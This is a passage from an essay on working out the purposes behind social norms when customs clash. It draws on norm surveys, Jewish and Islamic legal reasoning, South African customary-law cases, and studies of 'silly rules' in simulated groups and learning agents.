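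People may answer question 5 inaccurately, however. Nisbett and Wilson describe experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley in which people were less likely to help someone in distress when others were present. Participants insisted that the other people had made no difference, no matter how the researchers asked. Members of A may likewise insist that they would leave food no matter what anyone thought. A safer method is to give several groups versions of a story about a guest that differ only in what the hosts expect, then compare what each group says the guest will do.

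### Cases that separate rival purposes

Stories can also test one purpose against another. They extend the boundary test that courts used on guest statutes by letting interviewers invent cases that rarely happen. Suppose a dog clears all the plates before the host returns to the room, so she will never know who finished. Members should say that a guest could have finished if leaving food is meant to reassure hosts, but that the guest should have left some anyway if it is meant to teach restraint. In another story, the host announces before the meal that she would love to see empty plates. If members say that guests may then finish, their answer again favors reassurance.

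Members can answer by judging a particular guest, without having a theory of their custom, much as a native speaker can tell whether a sentence sounds right without knowing the grammatical rule. But Royzman's results show how the method can fail. A member who thinks hosts always find out won't believe that this one will remain ignorant. She will object to the empty plate because she cares about reassuring the host, but she will appear to care about restraint. The interviewer should ask her afterwards whether she found the story believable.

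Observing what members do is another way to check their explanations. The anthropologist Victor Turner, who studied the Ndembu in the 1950s in what is now Zambia, contrasted what people say a ritual symbol means with what they do with it. Ndembu told him that a tree with milky sap stood for breast milk, the bond between mother and child, and the unity of their society. But in the girls' puberty ritual held at the tree, women mocked the men, and the girl's own mother could not join the dancing around it. The behavior showed conflicts that the explanations left out.

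Turner treated the Ndembu's explanations of the tree, their use of it, and its place among other symbols as separate kinds of evidence about its meaning. He didn't conclude that their explanations were wrong. The same approach suits the earlier example in which members of A criticize only poor guests for clearing their plates. The members may be sincere when they talk of reassuring hosts, even if the custom also reinforces poor people's low status.

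### What is wrong with laughing in a library?

*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) reports the largest body of testimony about everyday norms, the Global Study of Everyday Norms. The study surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies in 2023 and 2024. It combined 15 behaviors, such as eating, kissing and arguing, with 10 situations, such as a funeral, a bus and a job interview. Participants rated how appropriate some of the resulting 150 scenarios were.

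Smaller groups, averaging 326 people per scenario worldwide, also said what someone who disapproved of the behavior would see as the main problem. They could answer that it was inconsiderate, vulgar or lacking in sense, that nobody would disapprove, or that the problem was something else. This is a better question than "Why do you do this?" because people can answer it without explaining their own behavior or sharing the disapproval.

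To see whether societies agree about these concerns, the researchers split the societies into two halves by "individualistic morality", which is how much people prioritize protecting individuals over loyalty, authority and purity. The two halves gave very similar answers. They also compared how much weight people in each society said they gave a concern with how strongly that concern predicted their ratings.

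| Concern | Example | Agreement between the two halves (r) | Variation not explained by the behavior alone | Match between stated and actual weight (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulgar | Kissing in a job interview | 0.96 | 9% | 0.37 |
| Inconsiderate | Laughing out loud in a library | 0.92 | 60% | 0.84 |
| Lacks sense | Reading a newspaper at the movies | 0.88 | 79% | 0.25 |

The answers explain a lot about which behavior people accept. Across the 15 behaviors, concerns about vulgarity and inconsiderateness together account for 72 percent of the variation in average ratings. Concerns about inconsiderateness and lack of sense account for 89 percent of the variation between situations for the same behavior. These figures partly reflect the design, because the concern scores count everyone who answered and so fall when more people say that nobody would disapprove. A scenario that nobody minds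 will therefore get low concern scores and a high rating almost automatically.

The researchers consider people's reports of their own priorities broadly accurate. This is fair for inconsiderateness, where the reports closely match people's judgments, but it overstates the accuracy of reports about vulgarity and good sense. An adviser can put some trust in a community that says it cares a lot about consideration, but its statements about how much it cares about the other two are much weaker evidence of how it judges.

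Even an accurate label may not reveal a norm's purpose. Societies with more individualistic morality judge senseless behavior more harshly, but this difference almost disappeared when the researchers accounted for how common people thought each behavior was. "That makes no sense" may partly mean "people don't do that", which only restates the custom. "Vulgar" is ambiguous too. Norms about vulgar behavior became stricter over 20 years, although the researchers had expected them to relax. They suggest that people may object to vulgarity because it offends others. If so, a visitor's vulgar gesture matters less when nobody present takes offense, but if people object because they think the gesture degrades whoever makes it, it matters just as much.

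The survey also found that participants mostly agreed about what was wrong with a behavior, and that societies differed more in how much they minded it. So in a typical clash, A and B might both think that kissing at a restaurant is vulgar, but only A cares enough to forbid it. Asking what A's norm is for would then reveal a purpose that B shares, and the adviser would still have to decide how much weight to give A's stronger feelings. Currie thought courts should refuse to do that kind of weighing.

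### Whose answer?

Averages can't show how much people in a society agree. A middling rating could mean that everyone mildly accepts a behavior or that half the people love it and half hate it. The sample was also young, with an average age of 27, and at least 55 percent of participants were students. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, a paper mostly about AI estimates of the survey's results, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) compared students' average ratings with those of the full samples in 54 societies and found them almost identical (r = 0.98). But the full samples included those same students, and the comparison covered how appropriate people found the behavior, not their reasons, so it is weak evidence of what older people think a norm is for.

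Imagine the adviser interviews several people from A about leaving food. The elders say it teaches restraint. The women who do most of the cooking say it reassures them that they made enough. A man whose relatives stopped inviting him after he repeatedly cleared his plate says it shows who belongs. A woman who moved away at 20 says rich families did it to show that they could afford the waste. Everyone may be sincere, and all four purposes may be real.

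At B's table, the elders' answer again creates a true conflict, while the cooks' answer creates a false one. An adviser who speaks only to elders or only to cooks therefore decides the case by choosing whom to interview, perhaps without noticing. Courts that hear evidence of custom depend on their choice of witnesses in the same way.

No group is the obvious authority. Elders may remember exceptions that younger people have forgotten, but they may also benefit from the rule, as they seem to with some of the Nigerian food taboos. On Yasawa, women learned the pregnancy taboos mostly from other women, so a male chief would be a poor source on them. A dissenter probably knows more about how the community punishes a breach than people who have never broken the rule. Someone who has left can speak without fear of punishment, but her knowledge may be out of date, and she may have left because she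 hated living there.

The adviser should keep each purpose that a substantial group recognizes, even if another has more support, and work out the case under each. The results will often agree. When they don't, it makes sense to give more weight to the people who would bear the loss in this case. No cook from A is at B's table tonight, so the cooks' need for reassurance isn't at stake. If restraint matters to the guest, she has something to lose by finishing. If it matters only to the elders back home, they may still say that every member's restraint concerns them. The guest can't settle that for all of A, but she can decide whether she owes it to the elders to leave the potato.

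## How have jurists reasoned about rules that give no reasons?

The elders and cooks of A can disagree about leaving food because nobody recorded a reason for it. Jewish and Islamic jurists have argued about a similar problem for more than a thousand years. Their rules, unlike customs, rest on sacred texts, but those texts often contain commands without reasons. South African judges have had to interpret customs that have no authoritative text. In each tradition, people still looked for the purposes behind the rules, and then worried about how others would use those purposes.

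### The widow's garment

Deuteronomy 24:17 forbids taking a widow's garment as a pledge for a loan but doesn't say why. Two second-century rabbis, Yehuda and Shimon, disagreed about whether the rule protects a rich widow. Their dispute appears in Hadran's *Bava Metzia 115*, an English edition of a page of the Babylonian Talmud.

Yehuda said that the rule against taking a widow's garment as a pledge covers every widow. Shimon said that a lender may take a pledge from a rich widow. He argued from a nearby rule that a lender must return a poor person's pledge whenever the borrower needs it. A lender who held a poor widow's garment would have to keep visiting her house to return it, and the neighbors would talk. A rich widow's pledge can stay with the lender, who therefore doesn't need to make the visits that would cause gossip.

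This is very close to interest analysis. Shimon identifies a purpose, finds that it isn't at stake for rich widows, and declines to apply the rule to them. But the rule could have other purposes. My Jewish Learning's *Bava Metzia 115* points out that loans in the Torah are usually a form of charity, and that collateral can add to a borrower's hardship. According to the Steinsaltz Center's *Bava Metzia 115a-b* (2017), some commentators attribute the rule to sympathy for an unfortunate woman. Yehuda's reading makes more sense on that view, because a rich widow's loss may be as painful as a poor widow's.

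People who accept Shimon's purpose can still disagree about how far it extends. In Sefaria's *Jerusalem Talmud Bava Metzia 9:13*, which attributes the opinions to different rabbis, the lender may take a rich widow's pledge but doesn't return it, because going to her house would give her a bad name. A note there cites another early text in which Shimon says that no woman's pledge can be returned, because frequent visits from a man would ruin her reputation. The same worry about gossip is a reason to protect poor widows in one text, but it applies to rich widows in another and to all women in a third. Brilmayer found this gap between purpose and reach in modern statutes.

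The Talmud also points out that the two rabbis seem to swap sides elsewhere. Deuteronomy 17:17 says that a king must not have many wives, so that his heart doesn't turn away from God. In Hadran's *Sanhedrin 21*, Yehuda lets a king marry as many women as he likes, as long as they don't turn his heart away. Shimon applies the limit even to wives like Abigail, who kept King David from sin.

| | Widow's pledge (no reason stated) | King's wives (reason stated) |
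|---|---|---|
| **Yehuda** | No pledge from any widow | Many wives are allowed if they don't turn his heart |
| **Shimon** | No pledge from a poor widow | Many wives are forbidden even if righteous, and so is a single wife who would turn his heart |

The Talmud's solution is that Yehuda limits a rule by its reason only when the text states the reason. Shimon thinks he could have worked out the reason himself. The words stating it would then be unnecessary, so he reads them as a second prohibition, against marrying even one woman who would lead the king astray.

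Yehuda's restraint is easy to apply to other laws, and it resembles Tobriner's refusal to consider merely conceivable purposes. Shimon's argument about the king depends on the belief that scripture contains no unnecessary words, which few people would believe of a statute and nobody could believe of a custom.

A stated reason can also widen a rule. Deuteronomy 24:6 forbids taking a millstone as a pledge, because whoever does so takes a person's livelihood. The Mishna, the early collection of law on which the Talmud comments, extends the ban to anything people use to prepare food. A later rabbi, Rav Huna, treated the reason as an extra prohibition, so someone who took a lower millstone received two sets of lashes. Rav Yehuda, another later rabbi, used the reason only to cover other tools and gave one set for the millstone.

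### Solomon's error

On the same page of *Sanhedrin*, Rabbi Yitzhak asks why the Torah usually leaves out its reasons. He answers that it revealed two, and that King Solomon, the greatest man in the world, stumbled over both. The Torah forbids a king to take many wives, so that his heart will not turn away. Solomon said he would marry many and not turn away, but in his old age his wives drew him to other gods. The Torah also forbids a king to collect many horses, so that he will not send people back to Egypt to get more. Solomon said he would collect them without going back, but chariots were soon coming out of Egypt at 600 shekels each.

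Solomon understood the purpose of the rule about wives. He read it as Yehuda did, and Yehuda's reading is respectable. But he wrongly predicted that the danger wouldn't arise in his own case, and he made this prediction while wanting the wives. The Mishna's main opinion avoids the problem by capping the number at eighteen, since a king can count his wives more reliably than he can predict how he will act in old age.

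This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to settle clashes by looking for false conflicts. A guest from A may be right that one clean plate in B won't hurt her self-restraint, but if she travels every week, she can say the same thing every week. Some rules achieve their purpose only if people follow them even when the purpose doesn't seem to be at stake.

The twelfth-century philosopher and jurist Maimonides defended the search for reasons behind the commandments. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Reasons for the Mitzvot (part I)* introduces the problem with Plato's question of whether God wants what is good because it is good, or whether things are good only because God wants them. If the second is true, the commandments are arbitrary and there are no reasons to find. In *The Guide of the Perplexed*, Maimonides argued that this view makes God less sensible than a human lawgiver, who at least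 acts for some purpose. He also cited Deuteronomy 4:6, where other nations admire Israel's laws as wise, which they could hardly do if the laws had no visible use.

Maimonides put two limits on the search for reasons behind the commandments. He held that a commandment as a whole has a purpose, but its details may not. There may be a reason for sacrifices but none for offering a lamb rather than a ram, and he had little patience with people who looked for reasons for such details. He also held that the law aims at what is good in most cases and shouldn't bend for the person it happens not to help, and that a lawgiver can't adjust the law to each person as a doctor adjusts medicine to each patient.

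Maimonides follows this second limit in his treatment of the widow. The Steinsaltz Center reports that he explained the rule by the contact a pledge would cause between lender and borrower, which is close to Shimon's reason. Yet his list of the commandments, Sefaria's *Sefer HaMitzvot, Negative Commandments 241*, forbids taking a pledge from a widow "whether poor or rich", as Yehuda did. Maimonides used the purpose to understand the rule but not to narrow it. This is prudent if, as Yeshivat Har Etzion warns, any rationale people propose is only a conjecture. But an adviser who never narrowed a norm by its purpose would never find a false conflict, because both norms would apply in full at every dinner.

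### The traveler who isn't tired

Islamic jurists found a way to let purposes shape a rule without asking people to judge their own cases. The Qur'an lets people who are ill or traveling during Ramadan, the month of fasting, break the fast and make up the days later, and says that God wants ease for people, not hardship. Jurists distinguish the benefit a ruling is meant to bring, its *hikma* (wisdom), from the fact that triggers it, its *'illa* (operative cause). For travelers, the wisdom is sparing them hardship and the operative cause is being on a journey.

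A traveler in a comfortable carriage may therefore break her fast even if she feels fine. A baker who works beside a hot oven at home can't use the travel exemption, even if he suffers far more than she does, though he may have another excuse if fasting makes him ill. Most jurists accepted these results because hardship varies from person to person and is difficult to check, while anyone can see whether someone is traveling. They wanted an operative cause to be apparent, stable from case to case, and suitable, meaning plausibly connected to the benefit. A minority would base a ruling directly on its wisdom, at least when that wisdom was clear and measurable enough.

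An observable trigger still needs a definition. The Hanafi school of law required a journey of three days, and the other three main Sunni schools settled on about two days. Relief from hardship explains why there should be some minimum, but not why it should be two days or three.

If the text didn't identify the operative cause, jurists had to find it. They recognized several methods, including these:

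1. **An explanation in a text.** Muhammad once told people not to store the meat of sacrificed animals for more than three days. He later lifted the ban and explained that he had imposed it because of poor people who had come to town.
2. **Consensus.** Jurists agreed that a father manages his child's property because the child is a minor.
3. **Elimination.** The jurist lists the features of the original case and discards those that can't explain the ruling. Wine is liquid, comes from grapes and intoxicates, but only the last feature is a plausible reason to forbid it.
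4. **Presence and absence together.** Grape juice is lawful, becomes unlawful when it turns into wine, and is lawful again once it turns into vinegar. The ban comes and goes with the power to intoxicate.

The last two methods resemble the boundary test that courts applied to guest statutes but are stricter. Even so, they don't always give one answer. According to a well-known report, a man told Muhammad that he had slept with his wife while fasting in Ramadan. Muhammad told him to free a slave, to fast for two months if he couldn't, or to feed sixty poor people if he could do neither. Jurists agreed that the man's identity was irrelevant. The Shafi'i and Hanbali schools attached the penalty to sex during the fast, while the Hanafi and Maliki schools attached it to breaking the fast on purpose, so they also applied it to deliberate eating.

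### Can a broad purpose justify anything?

Jurists also asked what the law as a whole is for. Al-Ghazali, who died in 1111, listed five purposes (*maqasid*) in *al-Mustasfa*: protecting religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. He defined a benefit as whatever protects these five, and distinguished it from what people find advantageous.

One objection is that purposes this broad can support almost any ruling. Protecting property, for example, could justify a ruling for a creditor who wants his money or for a debtor about to lose her house.

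Al-Ghazali discussed a king who had broken the Ramadan fast in the same way as the man in the report. A scholar told the king to fast for two months, although freeing a slave comes first in the list of penalties. The scholar reasoned that freeing slaves was too easy for a king to deter him. This is quite a persuasive account of what penalties are for, but Al-Ghazali rejected the advice because it contradicted the text. He warned that such reasoning would let people alter every rule as circumstances changed.

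Al-Ghazali was almost as strict when no text covered the case. If an enemy army advanced behind Muslim captives and would otherwise overrun the whole community, he would let the defenders shoot, because the benefit is necessary, certain and shared by everyone. He wouldn't let the passengers of a sinking boat throw one person overboard, since that would save only the people in the boat.

Al-Shatibi, a jurist in fourteenth-century Granada, argued in *al-Muwafaqat* that jurists discover the law's purposes by induction from many rulings. Travelers may break the fast and shorten their prayers, sick people may pray sitting down, and people without water may clean themselves for prayer with earth. One of these rulings alone wouldn't prove that the law aims to relieve hardship, but together they leave little doubt, much as many independent witnesses can establish what one can't. Al-Shatibi also held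 that people should normally comply with rules of worship without relying on reasons, but that jurists should look for the reasons behind rules on ordinary dealings such as trade.

This is a good reply to the charge that jurists invent purposes, but it helps less when two well-supported purposes conflict, as with the creditor and the debtor. Jurists ranked benefits as necessities, needs and refinements, which settles some conflicts, but here both parties can claim a necessity. Not every jurist accepted al-Ghazali's limits. Al-Tufi (d. 1316) argued that in ordinary dealings the general benefit could prevail over a specific text.

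### Living and official custom in South Africa

Vuyo Mgolombane, a carpenter, died in October 2002 without a will. He had lived with Nontupheko Bhe and their younger daughter in a temporary shelter in Khayelitsha, Cape Town, and had bought the land it stood on. Their elder daughter was staying with Mgolombane's father. Under the customary rule of male primogeniture, a man's eldest son succeeds him, or, if he has no male descendants, his father or another male relative does. A magistrate therefore named Mgolombane's father, who lived far away in the Eastern Cape, as sole heir. The father planned to sell the property to pay for the funeral.

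Langa (2004) wrote the majority judgment of South Africa's Constitutional Court in *Bhe and Others v Khayelitsha Magistrate and Others*. He distinguished official customary law, the version in statutes, court decisions and textbooks, from living customary law, which people actually follow. He thought the official version was generally a poor reflection, or even a distortion, of the true one. Officials under colonial rule and apartheid had written customs down in ways that exaggerated the power of men, and the written versions then stayed fixed as families changed. A law reform commission reported that the youngest son sometimes inherited in place of the eldest and that widows often took over their husbands' land, but magistrates kept applying the official rule.

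Langa and Justice Ngcobo, who dissented in part, largely agreed that the rule's main purpose was to keep the family and its property together. The heir took over the dead man's position, managed the land and cattle for everyone's benefit, and had to support the dependants, with his own money if necessary. The rule was meant to keep dependants housed, but in *Bhe* two of them were about to lose their home because of it.

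The judges explained the exclusion of women differently. Langa attributed it to a patriarchal system that treated women as perpetual minors. Ngcobo quoted a scholar's explanation that people expected a daughter to marry into another family and put that family's interests first.

Ngcobo's survey of other African countries contains some evidence on this point. Among the Igbo of Nigeria, a daughter may succeed her father if he has no son or other male relative and she stays unmarried in his house to raise children there. This fits the worry about marriage well. But only her sons can succeed her, even if she has a daughter who stays at home, which fits patriarchy better. In a Ghanaian case, a paramount chief defended the exclusion on the ground that family property might pass to another family. The court replied that a successor holds the property only for life, after which the family appoints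 someone else. The chief had also helped to settle an earlier dispute by giving a sister a share of her father's estate. None of this shows what Mgolombane's own community thought, but the Ghanaian case is a useful example of checking an official's testimony against the official's conduct.

Langa thought the rule's purpose had once made it tolerable. But heirs in modern cities often took the property without the duties, so the duty of support could no longer justify the discrimination. The court struck down the rule as it applied to inheriting property and replaced it with an adapted version of the general inheritance statute until Parliament acted.

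Ngcobo also found the exclusion of women unjustifiable but wanted to keep the rest of the rule, because its purpose still mattered. He would have deleted the reference to males so that an eldest daughter could succeed. He accepted the preference for the eldest child, which avoids long disputes and matches the eldest's duty to look after the others. He also warned that the general statute could defeat the custom's purpose. If both parents die and one of their children insists on an equal share, the family may have to sell the house where the younger children live.

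I think Ngcobo's approach is more useful when norms clash, because it separates the part of a custom that serves its purpose from the part that doesn't.

The judges also disagreed about how much evidence they needed. Langa said that the court knew too little about living customary law to develop the rule, and feared that doing so case by case would be slow and inconsistent. The Chief Justice had invited the National House of Traditional Leaders to comment, but it sent nothing. Ngcobo answered that a court needs evidence of what people do when it updates a custom to match their practice, but can work from the official rule when it brings the custom into line with the constitution.

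Ngcobo cited an earlier case that shows the first kind of development. The court held a marriage valid although the groom's father had taken no part in negotiating it. Parents' consent had mattered when they provided the *lobolo*, the payment to the bride's family, but by then young men could provide it themselves.

Ngcobo also proposed a rule for choosing between customary law and the general statute. The family would first try to agree. If they couldn't, a magistrate would decide what was fair, paying particular attention to children and other dependants. This doesn't require anyone to rank the two systems, and a similar approach would work quite well for informal norms, such as those at a dinner party.

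### Asking the Tsonga about a second wife

Modjadji Mayelane married Hlengani Moyana under Tsonga customary law in 1984. After he died in 2009, she learned that he had apparently married another woman, Mphephu Ngwenyama, in 2008. According to the South African Government's summary of *Mayelane v Ngwenyama* (2013), the Constitutional Court had to decide how far a first wife's lack of consent affects the validity of her husband's later marriage. The High Court had declared the second marriage invalid, and the Supreme Court of Appeal had reversed that part of its order.

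This time the Constitutional Court called for more evidence and received statements from community members, traditional leaders and experts. The witnesses gave more support to a duty to tell the first wife about a later marriage than to a strict requirement that she consent to it. The majority then developed Tsonga custom to require her consent. Dafel (2013), in *Mayelane v Ngwenyama and Another (Women’s Legal Centre Trust as Amicus Curiae)*, noted that the parties hadn't asked the court to do this and that it had heard no argument on the point.

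The judges all ruled for Mayelane but disagreed about the reasoning. According to the Constitutional Court of South Africa's record, Justice Zondo thought her evidence in the High Court was already enough to prove that Tsonga custom required consent. Justice Jafta and two colleagues saw no need to develop the custom in this case. So even when a court asks a community about its custom, the judges may disagree about what they were told and whether they needed to ask.

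The evidence also concerned what the rule was, but interest analysis requires knowing what the rule protects as well. A consent rule might protect the first wife's property, her dignity or the peace between two households. If it protects only her property, she may have nothing at stake in a second marriage that doesn't affect it.

In a case note on the judgment, Maithufi (2013) states that a later marriage without the first wife's consent is invalid under Tsonga customary law. In Zondo's view, Tsonga people already required this consent, while in the majority's view the rule is partly the court's decision about what they should require. A magistrate who later looks up the rule may not notice the difference, and official custom can drift away from living custom again. Radebe (2025) describes a more recent case, *Mgenge v Mokoena*, as typical of the trouble courts still have finding living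 custom, and says they often need to hear witnesses in person.

### What an adviser could borrow

An adviser could tie A's custom to an observable fact. If the evidence suggests that leaving food reassures hosts, the adviser could tell guests to leave food whenever the host comes from A, so they don't have to guess how tonight's host feels. This would protect guests from Solomon's mistake, but it would sometimes give the wrong answer, for instance when the host is from B but lived in A for twenty years and still worries about empty plates. The adviser also has to know the custom's purpose before choosing the fact, because if the custom teaches restraint, the relevant fact is where the guest comes from.

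Yehuda's demand for a stated reason would rule out almost every purpose for a custom. Al-Shatibi's induction is more promising. If people in A also never ask for salt and always praise the cook before tasting anything, several of their customs seem to protect the host's feelings. If they give children small portions and fast before festivals, restraint becomes a more plausible purpose. The adviser should write down which customs count as relevant before looking for a pattern, because it would be easy to remember only the customs that fit one explanation.

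Hearing from the community is the best protection against relying on a version of the custom that its members have abandoned. In *Bhe* the attempt failed because the traditional leaders didn't reply, and in *Mayelane* it required a new round of evidence in the country's highest court. At a dinner, the adviser may only need to ask the guest and the host one question each. If they agree on what to do with the potato, the adviser can follow Ngcobo and let them do it.

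## What if a norm has no purpose, or has outlived it?

Suppose the guest from A can't say why she leaves food, A's other customs form no pattern, and nobody can find an effect that keeps this custom going. The adviser may start to suspect that the norm has no purpose, but nobody can observe that directly. An investigator can only fail to find a purpose, and that can happen with quite different kinds of norm.

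### Norms that are hard to explain

Some norms exist because people need to do the same thing and it hardly matters what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) cites David Hume's example of two men in a rowboat, who have to row in time and do so without explicit agreement. The philosopher David Lewis developed the idea in 1969. On his account, people follow a convention because they expect others to, and they would have followed some alternative if everyone else had. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) gives the example of greetings. A group can shake hands, bow or kiss on the cheek, as long as everyone in it does the same. People in a group that bows could therefore easily explain why they have a greeting, but they would have no good answer if asked why it is a bow. Leaving food could be a convention like this if people in A just need some sign that a guest has finished.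 In that case they should be willing to switch to another sign, as long as everyone switches together.

Other norms mark who belongs to a group. Macanovic and colleagues (2024), in *Signals of belonging*, imagine hunters returning after a long absence while their band is in conflict with another. A familiar style of dress could show the people in camp that the hunters aren't enemies. The marker's content can be arbitrary. *The Coevolution of Cultural Groups and Ingroup Favoritism* (Efferson, Lalive and Fehr, 2008) reports an experiment in which symbols that meant nothing at first came to shape which groups formed and whom people favored, because they helped people who differed in some hidden way to coordinate. Unlike a greeting, a marker stops working if the neighbors adopt it. If everyone in B began leaving food, and people in A responded by inventing a new table manner, the old one was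 probably a marker.

A demand can also be useful because it requires sacrifice. People who don't care much about a group won't give up meat or a private income to stay in it, so such demands may keep out those who want the benefits without doing their share of the work. *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) tested this idea on 83 nineteenth-century American communes, which all needed their members' labor to survive. The religious communes imposed more than twice as many such demands as the secular ones. More demanding religious communes tended to last longer than less demanding ones, but secular communes showed no such pattern.

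So demanding sacrifices from members doesn't seem to be enough on its own. One explanation, which Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006) discuss in *Where Have All the Communes Gone*, is that members of religious communes expect their main reward after death, while members of secular ones expect a better life soon and can tell if they aren't getting it. Another possible explanation is that communes that last longer have more time to add rules.

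Bader and colleagues found less reason to think that religion itself helps communes survive. An earlier study of 143 communes had found that 63 percent of religious ones lasted ten years, compared with 17 percent of secular ones. But when Bader and colleagues studied 454 modern American communes, religion had no significant direct effect on survival between 1995 and 2000 once they accounted for other differences. Commune size, age and land ownership did matter. Joining fees and income sharing, the two economic costs in the data, weren't among the factors they report as significant. However, the directories they used left out traditional monasteries and Hutterite colonies, some of the most demanding communities in the country.

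A norm may also be a by-product of how people think, like the Fijian taboo on harmless freshwater eels that resemble moray eels. Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, suggests that much enforcement comes from a very simple process in which people like familiar behavior, feel uneasy about unfamiliar behavior, and are less friendly to whoever made them uneasy. A habit could become a norm this way without benefiting anyone.

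Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols (2025), in *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, showed how advice can turn into a prohibition. Participants read about imaginary creatures called Glerks, for whom some activity was unsafe, such as eating poisonous purple berries. They then wrote what a Glerk parent would tell a child, and each participant in the next "generation" learned about the activity only from one of these messages. Over four generations, the messages increasingly gave an instruction, such as not to eat the berries, without the reason. Agreement that the activity was forbidden averaged 3.48 on a six-point scale among people who read only the original text, and 4.32 in the fourth generation. Agreement that Glerks punish it rose from 3.21 to 3.82.

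Nobody in these chains set out to make a rule. But the berries in the story were still poisonous when the people passing on the rule no longer knew about the poison. So the fact that members can't explain a norm is weak evidence that it has no purpose.

A norm may also outlive its purpose. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) draws on an ethnography of the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil whose men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows. On nine foraging trips in one season, the men carried 402 arrows and used nine, because they shot most of their game with shotguns. Carrying so many arrows presumably made more sense before they had guns. But when one man made unusually long arrows with brightly colored feathers, the others mocked him. Bright feathers belong on the ornaments that men wear in religious rituals, and the Awá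 associate them with spirits and ancestors. So a custom can lose one purpose while members still have other reasons to care about it.

### What people learn from silly rules

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the Awá to introduce "silly rules", which are enforced norms whose content doesn't directly affect anyone's material welfare. They contrast these with important rules, such as speed limits, where one person's compliance directly benefits others. They stress that silly rules aren't silly to the people who follow them, and ask why groups have so many.

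Their answer is that silly rules let members find out safely whether the group still enforces its important ones. Someone who relies on a rule against theft wants to know whether bystanders would step in. They could find out by being robbed, but it's safer to watch how people react when somebody wears the wrong clothes to a funeral.

In their model, a group has 100 members. Some are punishers, who always punish a violation when they are bystanders, and the rest never do. Each round works as follows:

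1. Each member decides whether to stay. Those who leave get nothing from then on.
2. The computer pairs up the members who stayed, and punishers pay a small cost to signal that they are punishers.
3. One member of each pair becomes the potential victim and the other the bystander. Both learn whether a silly or an important rule applies.
4. An outsider obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise.
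5. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 point if the outsider obeys and loses 1 point if not. Under a silly rule, the victim gets nothing either way.

If we ignore the burden of signaling, staying benefits a member only if more than half of the members are punishers. Members don't know the true share, so they estimate it from the people they meet. If a member's experience amounts to six punishers and four non-punishers, she estimates a 60 percent chance that the next bystander is a punisher.

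The density of silly rules, *d*, is the share of interactions in which a silly rule applies. These interactions are added to the important ones, so a member has on average 1/(1 − *d*) interactions for each important one. At *d* = 0.9, she observes ten bystanders for every occasion on which she could get hurt.

If signaling is free, enough silly rules remove almost all of the risk of finding out whether to stay in a group. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this by considering a member who watches 1/√(1 − *d*) interactions and then decides whether to leave. On average, √(1 − *d*) of those interactions are important. At *d* = 0.99, she watches ten interactions, of which an average of 0.1 are important. As *d* approaches 1, the number of interactions she watches grows without limit, while the expected number of important ones falls toward zero.

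The simulations covered three situations, with 1,000 groups for each combination of settings.

| Situation | True share of punishers | Members' starting estimate | Effect of a higher density of silly rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable group | 60% | 60%, held confidently | Groups shrink and collapse more often, especially if signaling is expensive |
| False alarm | 60% | 60%, held with little confidence | If signaling is cheap, more groups survive |
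| Real decline | 40% | 60%, held with little confidence | If signaling is cheap, members leave a failing group sooner |

In the false-alarm case, about 75 percent of groups with a silly-rule density of 0.9 still existed after 250 time steps, with 50 members on average. Where silly rules were rarer, the groups that survived lost most of their members before they stabilized.

Signaling cost matters so much because it can cancel the gain from important interactions. With 60 percent punishers, a potential victim gains an average of 0.2 points from each important interaction. At a density of 0.9 and a signaling cost of 0.02, a punisher also loses 0.2 points to signaling for each one.

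The model depends on the assumption that people who punish breaches of silly rules also punish breaches of important ones. Real people may be strict about table manners and ignore a beating. If so, their reaction to bad manners won't help anyone predict whether they would stop a thief. Members in the model also never have to obey the rules, because only outsiders can break them, whereas a real dress code restricts the people it is supposed to help.

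### Practicing on harmless berries

Silly rules might also help a group by giving its members practice at enforcement. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this using reinforcement learning, in which software agents learn by trial and error which actions earn rewards. They released the work as a preprint in 2020, titled *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, and published the journal version in 2022 as *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*.

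Each population had 12 agents, and eight at a time gathered berries in a small simulated world. A berry was worth 4 points, but one color was poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent ate a poisonous berry, the berries it ate became worth only 1 point. By then the agent had usually eaten many other berries, so it was hard to learn which one had caused the drop.

Agents could also punish each other with a beam, which took 20 points from the agent using it and 35 from the target. The first condition had no taboos, so punishing never earned an agent points. In the second, the poisonous berry was taboo. Any agent that ate one looked a different color to the others, and whoever punished it gained 15 points. The third condition added an identical taboo on a harmless berry.

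Agents without taboos never learned to avoid the poison. Agents with one taboo did learn, and those with two learned faster. Populations with the extra taboo earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth of ten training periods, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment. The sixth-period difference is no longer significant after correcting for ten comparisons. The silly rule didn't significantly raise total earnings in the other periods.

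The order in which agents learned suggests why. Agents had no strong reason to avoid taboo berries until others became good at punishing, and a second taboo gave those others more violations to practice on. Among the 15 populations with one taboo, those that did more punishing early in training spent less time poisoned later (r = −0.79). The relationship was weaker and not statistically significant among the 15 populations with two taboos (r = −0.39). When the researchers put trained agents alone in a room with a single object, those from the two-taboo populations were quicker to punish a marked agent and more reluctant to approach a poisonous berry.

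The preprint reports that the extra taboo tended to help more when there were more agents, more kinds of berry or a longer delay before the poison took effect, though not consistently. For example, it helped most with eight agents, not ten.

Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they supplied the taboos, so the experiment can't show how a group comes to have them. They also supplied the reward for punishing. An offender looked the same whichever taboo it had broken, which made it easy for agents to apply what they had learned about punishing one violation to another. This may be harder for people, since someone who is good at noticing an empty plate may not be good at confronting a thief.

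### Does a norm without a purpose lose every clash?

Under interest analysis, we could assume that a community has nothing at stake in a norm with no identified purpose. If A's norm were like this, B's would take priority whenever B could name a purpose that the dinner affected. This works well for norms that only coordinate behavior. When a British driver keeps to the right in France, nobody thinks Britain has lost anything.

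As a general policy, it favors communities that are good at explaining themselves, or whose customs anthropologists happen to have studied. The losses also add up. A family from A living among people from B might hear at every school lunch, wedding and funeral that this custom has no purpose. Each decision could be reasonable on its own, but eventually the family would keep only the customs it could justify to B.

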